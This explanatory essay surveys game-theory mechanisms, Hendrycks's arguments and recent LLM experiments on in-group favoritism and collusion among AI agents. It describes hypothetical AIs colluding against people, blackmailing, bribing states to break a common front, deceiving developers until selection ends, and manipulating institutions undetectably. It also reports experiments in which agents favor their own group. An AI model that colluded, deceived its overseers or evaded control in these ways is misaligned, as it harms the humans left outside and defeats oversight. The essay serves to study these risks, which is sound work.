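# The dark side of cooperation: in-group favoritism, coalitions and cartels among AI agents

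## How can the mechanisms behind cooperation turn against outsiders?

In game theory and evolutionary biology, cooperation means giving something up so that another agent benefits. Defection means withholding that help, or breaking an arrangement for private gain. Researchers developed the theory to explain animals and people, but it applies to anything that chooses between the two, including AI agents. These are AI systems, today mostly large language models, that pursue a goal by taking actions, often among other such agents. Many people who work on AI safety want AI agents to cooperate with one another. But an agent that can't help everyone has to choose whom to help. If it treats members of its own group better than outsiders in the same position, it is showing in-group favoritism. Humans may well be the outsiders, as partners, rivals or customers of AI agents.

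Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, devotes Section 7.3 of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) to this problem. He argues that more cooperative AIs may be less safe for people, depending on what makes them cooperate. He still wants AIs to cooperate in many situations, and he calls cooperation "necessary, but not sufficient" for safety where many AIs interact.

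### The game and the people outside it

The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing is the better choice whatever the other suspect does, so both confess and serve three years each, when they would have served one each if both had stayed silent.

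In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, the biologist Martin Nowak (2006) builds on a model in which cooperating has a cost c to the cooperator and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Two cooperators each get b − c, and two defectors get nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. Both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each always saves c by defecting.

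Even the simplest examples of cooperation include third parties who lose when the players cooperate. In the original prisoner's dilemma story, two burglars cooperate by keeping quiet, and Hendrycks points out that the interests of the police don't count. He says that his example of two rival shopkeepers likewise ignores the customers. The shopkeepers undercut each other until both earn less than they would have earned at high prices, so for them cooperating means keeping prices up. Hendrycks also takes one device for producing cooperation from organized crime, where gangs threaten members who talk to the police. If the threat makes confessing worse by the equivalent of three years in jail, a suspect whose partner stays silent does better to stay silent too.

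On its own, natural selection works against cooperators. Nowak shows that defectors do better than cooperators in any mixed population, so cooperators gradually disappear, even though a population of only cooperators would have the highest average fitness. For cooperation to survive, some mechanism has to direct the benefits of helping back to the helpers. Hendrycks discusses five such mechanisms: direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, kin selection, group selection and institutions. The conditions he gives for the first four match Nowak's. These four all work by making help selective, which helps explain why they can be a danger to outsiders.

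### Direct reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means helping a partner who is likely to return the favor later. Let w be the probability that the same two agents meet again. Nowak compares two strategies: tit-for-tat, which opens with help and then copies the partner's last move, and permanent defection. With a probability w of another round each time, a relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A permanent defector takes b from a tit-for-tat player once and gets nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat holds its ground if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

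w > c/b.

Hendrycks's main human example is trade, in which a winemaker and a cheesemaker who expect to meet again each have a selfish reason to keep the other out of trouble. With AIs, he worries that a person may need several hours to return a favor that another AI returns in seconds, and that the person's favor may also be worth less to AIs as they become more capable.

Suppose, for illustration, that helping has a cost of c = 1 and the chance of meeting again is w = 0.9. If another AI returns a favor worth b = 3, then c/b is 0.33, well below w, and mutual help yields about 20 units over an expected ten rounds, compared with 3 for cheating once. If a human's slow return is worth only b = 1.05, then c/b rises to 0.95, above w, and ten rounds of mutual help yield 0.5, compared with 1.05 for cheating once. The AI then has reason to cheat the human even without any ill will, because the human's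 favor is just short of about 1.11, the smallest value that would keep the exchange going at w = 0.9.

The inequality is more favorable to humans than Hendrycks's conclusion because it tests each partner separately. A human whose favor is worth 1.5 passes easily (0.67 against 0.9), even if a better partner exists elsewhere. Hendrycks instead requires exchanges with humans to benefit an AI more than exchanges with other AIs do. That comparison matters only if the agent has to choose, because time or computing power it spends on the human is lost to the other AI. In that case, c should include the lost exchange. If helping the human means giving up a net gain of 2, c rises from 1 to 3, and a favor worth 1.5 is never enough to make up for it. Much of the argument depends on how often AI agents will face such a choice, which is an empirical question.

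Hendrycks had made the case earlier and more bluntly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which a section of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on heavily. The earlier paper argues that reciprocity protects humans only as long as they can benefit AIs. It compares the situation after that to how people treat ravens, with whom they rarely cooperate because they have no strong relationship of exchange. AIs would still have plenty to offer each other. The textbook adds that the favors AIs do offer humans could also be dangerous, because a powerful AI could use them to draw individual states out of a common front against it.

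### Indirect reciprocity

Two agents need not meet twice if word gets around. Indirect reciprocity means helping because a good reputation brings help from third parties, and it suits large populations where repeat meetings are rare. What it needs is information. Let q be the probability of knowing another agent's reputation, and suppose that cooperators help everyone except known defectors. A defector then collects b only from those who do not recognize it, which averages b(1 − q), while two cooperators get b − c each. Cooperation holds up if

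q > c/b.

Hendrycks gives the example of cleaner fish, which can eat either the parasites on a client fish or its mucus. Clients cooperate more with cleaners that have a record of eating parasites. People learn about one another's records through gossip and review sites, and AI agents could score one another's conduct.

Hendrycks sees two ways that reputation can cause harm. First, a blackmailer can threaten an agent that depends on its good name. Hendrycks imagines an AI that has seen someone's private information and threatens to expose it unless the person meets its demands. Second, a reputation for ruthlessness can be as useful as one for kindness. Armies cultivate a ruthless reputation to deter rivals, and some AIs might do the same to discourage people from exploiting or controlling them.

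Both dangers are plausible, but they arise because the same channels carry every kind of reputation, not from q > c/b, which concerns reputations for helping. Both also threaten people the reputation system already covers. The inequality has a more direct consequence for people outside the system, which Hendrycks does not draw out. With c = 1 and b = 3, q has to exceed one third. AI agents that automatically log each other's behavior could easily meet that threshold, but a human with no entry in the log would not. Agents that kept helping unknown humans would lose out to agents that stopped.

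### Kin selection

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. The arithmetic behind the joke is Hamilton's rule. Relatedness, r, is the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent: 1/2 for brothers, 1/8 for cousins. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

r > c/b,

because part of the benefit goes to other carriers of the same gene. Two brothers or eight cousins add up to exactly one Haldane.

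For AIs, Hendrycks replaces shared genes with similarity. An AI might make back-ups or variants of itself and then favor them, for instance when allocating computing resources. He calls this nepotism and compares it to an executive hiring an unqualified son or daughter. Section 7.3 gives no way to measure r for software, so the values below are placeholders, with c = 1 throughout.

| Who receives the help | Assumed r | Help worth 3 (r must exceed 0.33) | Help worth 10 (r must exceed 0.10) |
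|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | yes | yes |
| Close variant | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Distant variant | 0.2 | no | yes |
| Human | 0 | no | no |

The human row never changes, however large the benefit, because kin selection gives no reason to help when r is zero. The distant variant shows that an AI from another lineage can be nearly as much of an outsider as a person is, so kin selection does not put all AIs on one side and all humans on the other. Hendrycks says that AIs might favor their own variants over other AIs as well as over humans.

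In the 2023 paper he is less careful about that distinction. He expects AIs to have far more kinship with one another than with people, and notes that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs and would not want AIs to treat them the way humans treat cows. (The paper also prints Hamilton's rule backwards, with the cost-benefit ratio greater than relatedness; the textbook states it correctly.) This argument assumes that selection acts on AI systems roughly as it acts on animals, which is open to dispute.

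### Group selection

Group selection is the spread of cooperative traits because groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. In the model that Nowak describes, cooperators help others in their own group and defectors help nobody. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring join the same group. A group that reaches a certain size can split in two. Inside any mixed group the defectors multiply faster, but groups full of cooperators grow faster and split more often. For a maximum group size n and a number of groups m, cooperation can evolve if

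b/c > 1 + n/m.

The result assumes that payoffs affect reproduction only weakly and that groups rarely split. With b = 3 and c = 1, the group size n must be less than twice the number of groups m, so ten groups can sustain cooperation only if each has fewer than 20 members. With a hundred groups, the limit rises to 200. Cooperation within a group is therefore easier to sustain when there are many rival groups.

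Hendrycks imagines an economy in which AIs run most companies. Companies whose AIs work well together would drive out those whose AIs do not, and AIs would form "corporate coalitions" with other AIs to protect their interests. He foresees favoritism inside the group turning into hostility toward everyone outside it, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate readily within their own group and are often merciless to others. A group that has won an advantage may also try to keep it by exploiting or marginalizing outsiders. He thinks AIs are more likely to count other AIs as members of their group than to count humans.

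The evidence for this step is weaker than for the others. Hendrycks himself notes that biologists contest most of the proposed examples of group selection, presumably including chimpanzees. The cooperators in Nowak's model also only help their own group and do nothing to others, so the cruelty comes from the chimpanzee example rather than the model.

Outsiders still lose in the model, even though no one attacks them. Nowak limits the total population, so whenever one group splits, another goes extinct. This displacement seems a better guide than chimpanzee warfare to what the theory predicts for humans. Hendrycks argues along these lines in the 2023 paper that a group of AIs and humans can outcompete a group of AIs alone only if the humans add value, and that otherwise the AIs would do better to form their own groups.

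### Institutions and the AI Leviathan

Nowak's fifth mechanism is network reciprocity, in which agents deal only with their neighbors and cooperators survive by clustering together. It requires the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, to exceed k, the average number of neighbors. Hendrycks replaces it with institutions, by which he means large, deliberately designed and publicly accepted structures such as governments and the United Nations. *Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas* (2026) also goes beyond Nowak's list, starting with his five mechanisms and including punishment and reward among the later additions.

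Institutions change the payoffs. Suppose an authority fines every defection by an amount f. If defecting saves an agent c, the agent does better by cooperating when f > c, or when pf > c if the authority catches only a share p of defections. This works even if agents never meet again, don't know each other's reputations and don't share code. Such a rule could also protect outsiders if it covers offenses against them, but it doesn't have to. A gang that punishes informers uses a similar penalty to make its members cooperate against everyone else.

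Hendrycks lists corruption, free riding and inefficiency as the usual ways institutions fail, and gives price fixing as an example of corruption. He adds that advanced AIs might learn to manipulate existing institutions for their own benefit in ways that people could hardly detect. Section 7.3 gets little closer than this to discussing cartels, in which sellers keep prices high together and punish any member who undercuts the others. Hendrycks himself uses the terms favoritism, nepotism and corporate coalitions, but the analysis of AI cartels comes mainly from other authors.

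Hendrycks describes an "AI Leviathan", an institution that AIs would run themselves, named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. In the 2023 paper, many AIs with different goals would band together to stop any one AI from seizing control, much as early human groups, according to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, joined forces against would-be tyrants. Hendrycks thinks it may be the best defense once a selfish AI exists, since laws do little if nobody can enforce them. It works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the rest combined. It also creates a danger, because AIs that can act together against a rogue AI can also act together against people. In the textbook's version of this danger, groups within the Leviathan collude behind the scenes to further their own interests, or power ends up with a few AIs at the top.

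Hendrycks answers that the Leviathan must stay transparent and "symbiotic" with humanity, so that its members continue to need humans. But this depends on reciprocity between humans and AIs, which he expects to fail once humans have little to offer. He recognizes the problem, and in the 2023 paper he points out that unequal partnerships do survive in nature. Algae that live inside corals, for example, give up as much as 90 percent of the organic material they make in exchange for shelter and raw materials. He suggests that engineers could create such dependence artificially by building AIs that cannot function properly unless humans are doing well. He expects this to help in the short term but warns that evolutionary pressure may eventually produce AIs that get around it.

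## When does a cooperating group shut others out, and does the reasoning apply to AI?

Nowak describes a group-selection model in which cooperators ignore outsiders, but the model leaves out how they came to decide who counts as an outsider. In other researchers' simulations, agents can tell insiders from outsiders, so favoritism itself can spread or die out.

### Three models in which favoritism evolves

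The political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published the best-known of these models in 2006. Their agents live on a grid, and each has one of four visible, arbitrary colors. An agent inherits its color along with two rules, one for whether to help neighbors of its own color and one for whether to help neighbors of other colors. Helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing and raises the neighbor's chance by more. After 2,000 rounds, about 75 percent of agents were ethnocentric, helping only their own color. Another 15 percent helped everyone, 8 percent helped nobody, and 2 percent helped only other colors.

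The result depends on offspring settling next to their parents, which means an agent's neighbors are often its relatives and helping them is largely kin selection. The colors let agents turn away strangers, but cooperation can evolve without the colors. When Bausch (2015) removed the groups from the model in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, more cooperation evolved. Favoritism can apparently take over a population without making it more cooperative. Bausch also found that Hammond and Axelrod's results are sensitive to their assumptions about geography.

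Hammond and Axelrod's agents can withhold help but can't attack anyone. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) includes fighting, so it models the step from favoritism to hostility, for which Hendrycks relied on chimpanzees. It simulates 20 groups of 26 foragers. Each forager is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant.

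Without war, altruism and parochialism both tend to disappear, because each leaves a forager worse off. An altruist gives up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a common pot, but the whole group shares that 0.02, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. A tolerant forager gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of another group when the two groups meet peacefully. Parochial foragers miss out on these gains, which can add up to 0.026, more than anyone can get from their own group's pot.

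War changes this because only parochial altruists fight. The more parochial members two groups have, the more likely their meeting is to turn hostile. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference in the groups' shares of fighters, so if 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are fighters, the chance is 20 percent. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die, and if the stronger group wins, half of the survivors on the losing side die too. The winners' children take their places.

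The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people are parochial altruists, and three quarters of meetings between groups are hostile. In the peaceful state, only 4 percent are parochial altruists, and most people are tolerant but not altruistic. Peace therefore depends on the gains from exchange between groups, and the people who sacrifice most for their own group are the ones who go to war. The population can switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations.

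Larger groups and more migration between groups both make war and parochial altruism rarer, because they make groups more alike, and evenly matched groups in this model avoid fighting. The result depends on winners replacing losers with their own offspring. Software could do this easily by copying itself, but the model also needs groups of AIs that can destroy each other, which is a much bigger assumption. Even for humans, Choi and Bowles showed only that genes for parochial altruism could have evolved together with war, not that people have such genes.

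The model that transfers most easily to machines comes from Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018). *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* simulated 100 agents who use reputation to decide whether to donate, and the model needs neither genes nor violence. The rule that came to dominate was to give to anyone whose reputation is at least as good as one's own. An agent with prejudice α discounts an outsider's reputation, multiplying it by 1 − α before comparing it with its own. An unprejudiced donor with a reputation of 3 gives to an outsider with a reputation of 4, but at α = 0.5 the outsider's 4 counts as 2, and the donor refuses. The donor's own group applies the same discount when it judges the refusal, so the donor loses no standing within the group.

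Agents start without prejudice, and small random changes introduce it. After each round of 5,000 donation games, some agents copy another agent's strategy, and they are more likely to copy one that has done well. Prejudice became established within 10,000 rounds, and cooperation rose along with it, mostly inside groups. Prejudiced agents kept what they would have given to outsiders and still received help from their own group, while unprejudiced agents continued giving to outsiders who gave nothing back.

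Contact with outsiders weakened prejudice the most. When agents met outsiders in more than 80 percent of their games, they needed a good reputation with everyone, so prejudice put them at a disadvantage. Copying successful strategies from the whole population, instead of only from one's own group, also reduced prejudice and increased cooperation. Once prejudice was universal, dividing the population into more subgroups helped to reverse it, but only when about nine in ten games were with outsiders. Unequal group sizes strengthened prejudice. With a 90/10 split, it spread quickly through the small group and then reached the large one.

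Whitaker and colleagues suggest that populations of simple autonomous machines could develop prejudice in this way. Their results also give a rough idea of where to expect it. AI agents that get most of their benefits from dealing with people would be in the high-contact case, where prejudice gives no advantage, but agents that mainly deal with and learn from each other would not be.

Favoritism may not even require prejudice. Earlier models of reputation produced it through a double standard, which counted helping an insider as good and helping an outsider as bad. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, instead let each group share reputation information only among its own members, and found that this promotes favoritism. A group of AI agents that kept a private log of one another's conduct would be sharing information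 in much the same way.

### Exclusion without evolution

Agents can also shut someone out simply by calculating. Suppose two AIs and a human have to divide 100 units by majority vote. Any two of them can pass a division that leaves the third with nothing. If the AIs agree to take 50 each, the human can offer one of them 60 and keep 40, and both of them gain. But then the abandoned AI can offer the human 50, and so on. Any division can be overturned this way. Each player belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' totals add up to 200. At least one pair therefore holds less than 67, and its members could do better by taking the whole 100. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core. No player is guaranteed a share or permanently shut out.

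Now suppose the winners have to trust each other to hand over the shares after the vote. The AIs trust each other completely but count a human promise at half its value. Even if the human offers one of them all 100 units, that AI will value the offer at 50, which is no better than what it already has. The human stays excluded, even though neither AI is hostile to the human.

The more an AI discounts human promises, the more a human has to offer to break up the pair. If the AI counts a promise at a fraction d of its value, the offer has to exceed 50/d. At a 20 percent discount (d = 0.8), any offer above 62.5 is enough, so the human can keep just under 37.5, at least until the abandoned AI makes a counteroffer. At a 40 percent discount, the human has to offer more than about 83, and at 50 percent or higher, no offer is enough. An unequal deal between the AIs is easier to break. If they split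 the 100 units 60/40, the AI with 40 will accept a human offer above 80 even at a 50 percent discount.

People in this position would gain more from being believed than from being liked. Paying in advance, or leaving the payment with a third party that both sides trust, would bring d close to 1 and let the human bargain again. A real AI might discount human promises because, for example, people have broken them before or no court would enforce a promise made to a machine. The example doesn't establish how large the discount would be, but it shows that moderate distrust leaves room for bargaining, while somewhat more distrust rules it out.

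### When AIs make the offers

AIs could also make credible promises, and these could harm people. Hendrycks imagines that an autonomous AI system causes a catastrophe and the world's governments agree to restrict or roll back all such systems. Powerful AIs then offer rewards to any state that breaks the agreement. In return, the state might give them resources, or let them mix with its population so that nobody could attack them without killing civilians.

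In international relations, "balancing" means that states join forces against a threatening power, and "bandwagoning" means that they join that power for a share of the gains. Hendrycks compares the AIs' offer to a military coup, in which the plotters promise rewards to whoever joins them first. Each defection makes the plotters more likely to win, which gives the next person more reason to defect.

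A made-up example shows why the states could all end up worse off. Suppose ten states form a common front whose success is worth 100 to each of them, and each defection lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. A state that defects loses 10 in expectation. If the AIs offer it 30, it gains 20 by accepting, whatever the others do. But if all ten accept, the front collapses and each state has 30 instead of 100. In a larger front, a smaller reward can persuade each state to defect. If there are a hundred states and each defection lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, any reward above 1 is enough.

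The states could change this calculation by punishing defectors, as in any collective action problem. The AIs would also face the difficulty that the human faced in the vote, because governments that had just lived through an AI catastrophe would have good reason to discount an AI's promises. Hendrycks says only that states sometimes bandwagon, so the argument is a reason to think a common front would have a weakness, but not enough to conclude that it would fail.

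### Natural selection or breeding?

The arguments about voting and bandwagoning assume only that agents pursue their interests. The evolutionary models also assume that successful traits spread, and researchers disagree about whether this happens to AI systems in the way the models require.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* relies on biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires DNA. AI agents differ because their users want different things. New versions resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs and imitate competitors. The agents that work best spread fastest because companies adopt them to keep up with rivals.

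The next step in the argument is to explain why the winners would be bad for people. The paper's example is a company that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, while other companies tell theirs not to break it. The first agent can do everything the others can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught, so it will tend to outperform them. One careful developer can't prevent this, because somebody else will build the less scrupulous agent.

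The paper calls agents like these "selfish", meaning that their behavior spreads their own information at the expense of others, whatever they intend. According to an appendix, the paper often applies the word even to AIs that are altruistic toward other AIs but not toward humans. In those cases, "selfish" roughly describes in-group favoritism.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders decide which dogs have more. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, and Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers every kind of selection, then draws conclusions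 that hold only for the blind kind. Developers choose which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so in their view AI is a domesticated species.

Hendrycks had already argued in the 2023 paper that the distinction makes little difference in practice, because developers under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would choose freely. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power also faced strong economic or national competition, yet both became much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe designs. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, since it has far more uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well. But breeders' selection wasn't blind even though they didn't understand genes.

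The comparison with breeding is weaker when an AI can hide the relevant trait. A breeder can select against biting without knowing why dogs bite, but only by seeing which ones do. An AI that understands how developers are selecting it could behave well until the selection is over. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would try to subvert its own domestication this way, but reply that it must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point about evolution, but, as they acknowledge, it offers little protection against an AI that became selfish in some other way.

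Their argument is also stronger against selfishness than against favoritism. They acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred some dogs to be vicious toward anyone but their guardian. A company might likewise want agents that work smoothly with its other agents and drive a hard bargain with everyone else. Such agents would sell well without deceiving anyone or escaping anyone's control. The in-group would then be the company, including its human owners, and the outsiders its customers and competitors. Ordinary market selection seems more likely to produce this than a united front of AIs against humanity.

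Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion in one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would be like domestic animals gone feral, and selfish, power-seeking systems could evolve. Even then, the two philosophers expect highly intelligent AIs to plan their own evolution rather than leave it to chance. That is only partly reassuring for the people outside, because the AIs' preferences would decide the outcome.

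### What could "relatedness" mean for copies of one model?

Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favors help that leads to more copies of whatever causes the helping. A bee that dies defending its hive spreads its genes because its relatives survive to reproduce. Kin selection seems to be the mechanism that fits AI best, because software can copy itself perfectly and two copies of one model would seem to have a relatedness, r, of 1. But if one copy of a language model helps another win a negotiation, no new copies need follow. Any that do follow depend on whether customers and developers notice and like the result.

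It is also unclear what information copies must share to count as kin. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* treats relatedness as shared information, but an AI agent contains several kinds of information. Suppose two companies use the same model, one to buy and one to sell. The two agents have identical weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) but opposite instructions. They are close kin if success leads people to copy the model, but unrelated if it leads people to copy the instructions. Developers also constantly borrow ideas from one another, and Boudry and Friederich note that this tangles the lines of descent on which natural selection depends.

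The 2023 paper itself gives two reasons not to expect all AIs to form one family. An agent might prefer to make varied offspring, because a rival that found a weakness in one exact copy could exploit it in all of them. An agent may also do better by competing with rivals that carry different information than by colluding with them.

Copies could still favor each other for a reason that has nothing to do with descent, which is that they tend to make the same choices. Suppose an agent believes that its copy will help with a probability of 90 percent if it helps and 20 percent if it doesn't. Helping then raises its expected benefit by 0.7b at a cost of c, so it should help if

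0.7 > c/b.

This is Hamilton's rule with the difference between the two probabilities in place of r. That difference would be zero for a human whose choice has no connection with the agent's, just as r is zero for unrelated individuals in kin selection. Decision theorists disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice is only evidence of the copy's choice and doesn't cause it. An AI that accepted the reasoning would have a reason to cooperate with its copies from the first meeting, without evolution, reputation or repeated contact.

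That kind of favoritism requires an agent to know, or at least suspect, that it is dealing with a copy. Hammond and Axelrod gave their agents visible colors, but an AI agent may see only its partner's text. Kin selection can also work without recognition if relatives end up next to each other, as they do on their grid. A company that has thousands of copies of one model work mainly with one another would create the same conditions by default.

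## Do AI agents favor their own group, or other AIs over humans?

Most experiments on language models tell each agent which group it and its partners belong to, so the agent doesn't have to work this out itself. Some use arbitrary groups, which can reveal what causes favoritism. Only experiments that distinguish AIs from humans can show whether agents side with other AIs against people.

Models probably picked up the tendency from human writing. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how 77 models completed sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, praised the in-group and disparaged the out-group. But completing a sentence about "us" has no consequences for the model or anyone else, so other researchers have given agents resources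 to share.

### Sharing points in arbitrary groups

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate choices under slightly different conditions, such as with the group names visible or hidden. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave to the insider minus the points it gave to the outsider. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main experiments on three Claude models.

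In earlier experiments of this kind, the agent had to give away all the points and could keep none. Group names alone led the typical model that reacted to them to favor the insider by about 6 points there, or 8 points for the insider and 2 for the outsider. When Chen let agents keep points for themselves, the gap fell to about 2 points.

Chen argues that having nothing to lose encourages a model to play the part of a loyal group member, and that it mostly stops when loyalty means giving up points. Changes to the prompt support this. When told they would receive nothing either way, agents gave all ten points to one side more than half the time. That share fell to a quarter when Chen deleted the sentence telling them this, and to zero when they could keep points.

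Part of the drop, though, occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide unequally. In the prompt test, agents that could keep points kept about four and favored their own group by about 2.6 points. The insider therefore got roughly 4.3 of the remaining six points, or about 70 percent, compared with 80 percent in an 8–2 split. In that test, the group name still strongly influenced how agents divided the points they gave away.

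Memory of the ten rounds had the opposite pattern. It added little favoritism when giving was free, often because agents who saw only the names already gave nearly everything to the insider. When agents could keep points, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds, and agents extended the favoritism to strangers who had a group name but had never played. Agents with a history also gave away more in total, so some of the added favoritism came from greater generosity, mainly toward insiders.

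These numbers depend on the prompt's wording, especially for weaker models. The history effect disappeared in GPT-4.1 mini when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, but it persisted in nine stronger models under every wording Chen tried.

### Agents copy what they have seen

Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones to find out what mattered in the history. The table shows favoritism for five of the models. In these runs, agents could keep points and recognized one another by name but saw no group labels. A negative number means the agent favored the outsider.

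| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other group | Groups favored themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

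With an even-handed history, favoritism stayed below 1.6 points on every model, and it reversed on every model when the history showed the agent's own group favoring the other side. This reversal is better evidence than the original comparison, because greater generosity alone can't explain why an agent would start to prefer outsiders. Chen concludes that the agents have no lasting attachment to their group and simply conform to what they have seen it do.

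GPT-6 Astra favored its own group mainly when it saw other agents favoring theirs. In the unscripted games, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but every game began with even splits, so Astra had never seen anything else. After a history of partisan choices, it favored its own group by 5.6 points, and the other agents' choices accounted for nearly all of that. When Chen showed Astra only its own partisan record, it favored its group by 0.2 points.

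Claude Opus 5.5 also split points evenly in the unscripted games. It barely copied the favoritism it saw, but it did copy generosity toward the other group, and it rewarded outsiders who had been generous. Chen's experiments don't show what in its training makes it resist one norm and follow the opposite one.

The last column of the table shows what agents did when an individual's record conflicted with the habits of the group. Agents running on the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider, while those on the four smallest models gave more to the insider. Showing group names made some mid-sized models favor their own group more. GPT-4o, for example, went from favoring the generous outsider by 1.3 points to favoring the stingy insider by 1.4.

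The obvious remedy for anyone building a team of agents is to establish even-handed habits early, before there is a record of favoritism to copy. Astra's results suggest that this has to cover the whole population, because an even-handed agent may start favoring its own group once it sees others do so. A good record also helps only those who have had the chance to build one. In a later experiment where agents could change groups, most of the models gave about 9 points to an established member and 1 to a newcomer. A person joining a team of agents could be in the newcomer's position, but Chen did not test humans.

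Measures that repair cooperation inside a group can also restore in-group favoritism. Chen had two members of an agent's own group mistreat it for five rounds while the others went along. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra favored its group by 9.3 points if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded the offenders, compared with 2.3 points if nobody had intervened.

### Dividing points between AIs and humans

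*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether agents would give less to people. In the experiment, 64 agents chose among 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. The seventh option split the points evenly, and lower-numbered options gave more to the agent's own group.

When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice was well below the middle. In the version where the outsider lost one point for each point the insider gained, the average was 4.2, which gives the insider about 15 points and the outsider about 9. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the average rose to 6.7, or about 12 points each. Telling them this also eliminated favoritism in the two versions with different exchange rates.

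These agents discriminated against other AIs but not against humans. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which overrides their usual favoritism. The researchers also found that favoritism returned when agents came to believe the other side wasn't human.

The result is encouraging, but the agents gave up nothing by being fair to humans, just as they gave up nothing by being loyal in the earlier experiments. Chen's work suggests that such choices are a poor guide to choices that require a sacrifice, so the fairness might not last if the agent, its task or its owner had something to lose. The humans were also only labels in a prompt, so the agents had no history with them and nothing to gain from them later.

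Training can create prejudice against some humans, too. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on texts that described users of AI assistants as either cooperative or antisocial, then tested them in a trust game. In the game, the model sends money to another player, the amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. After ten exchanges in which the other player reciprocated, models trained on the antisocial descriptions still sent only $3.70 to a user of AI assistants, compared with $7.30 to a person described in general terms. Models trained on the cooperative descriptions sent about $8.60 to both. A good record didn't fully overcome what the models had learned about the group, whereas it overrode the group's habits for Chen's stronger models.

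### Whose answer does a model believe?

An agent can also favor its group by trusting what the group tells it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer. They tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using nine sets of questions in which each question had one correct answer. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, they showed it the question again with the answers of seven peers, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons.

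The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when their peers were unlabeled. When the prompt identified the model as an AI and its peers as AI assistants, the rate rose to 17.4 percent. When the prompt described the peers as human, the rate was 11.8 percent, not significantly different from the rate with unlabeled peers.

Peers from the model's own color group raised the rate almost as much, to 16.4 percent, even though the colors were arbitrary and carried no information about skill. A reasonable judgment that AI assistants are good at exam questions may therefore not fully explain their influence. More strikingly, a wrong majority from the other color group persuaded the models only 4.2 percent of the time, so they trusted humans much more than they trusted arbitrary outsiders. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models did not treat humans like a typical out-group.

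Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may have taught models to take human opinions seriously, or models may already treat unlabeled study participants as human. In the second case, the human label would change little because it adds no information, and the rise with AI peers would be a direct preference for AI opinions over human ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

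The effect is smaller in models than in people. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, people gave in to a wrong majority 32 percent of the time when nobody mentioned groups, and 58 percent of the time when the majority came from their own group. The increase was 26 percentage points, compared with about 4 for models with AI peers. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

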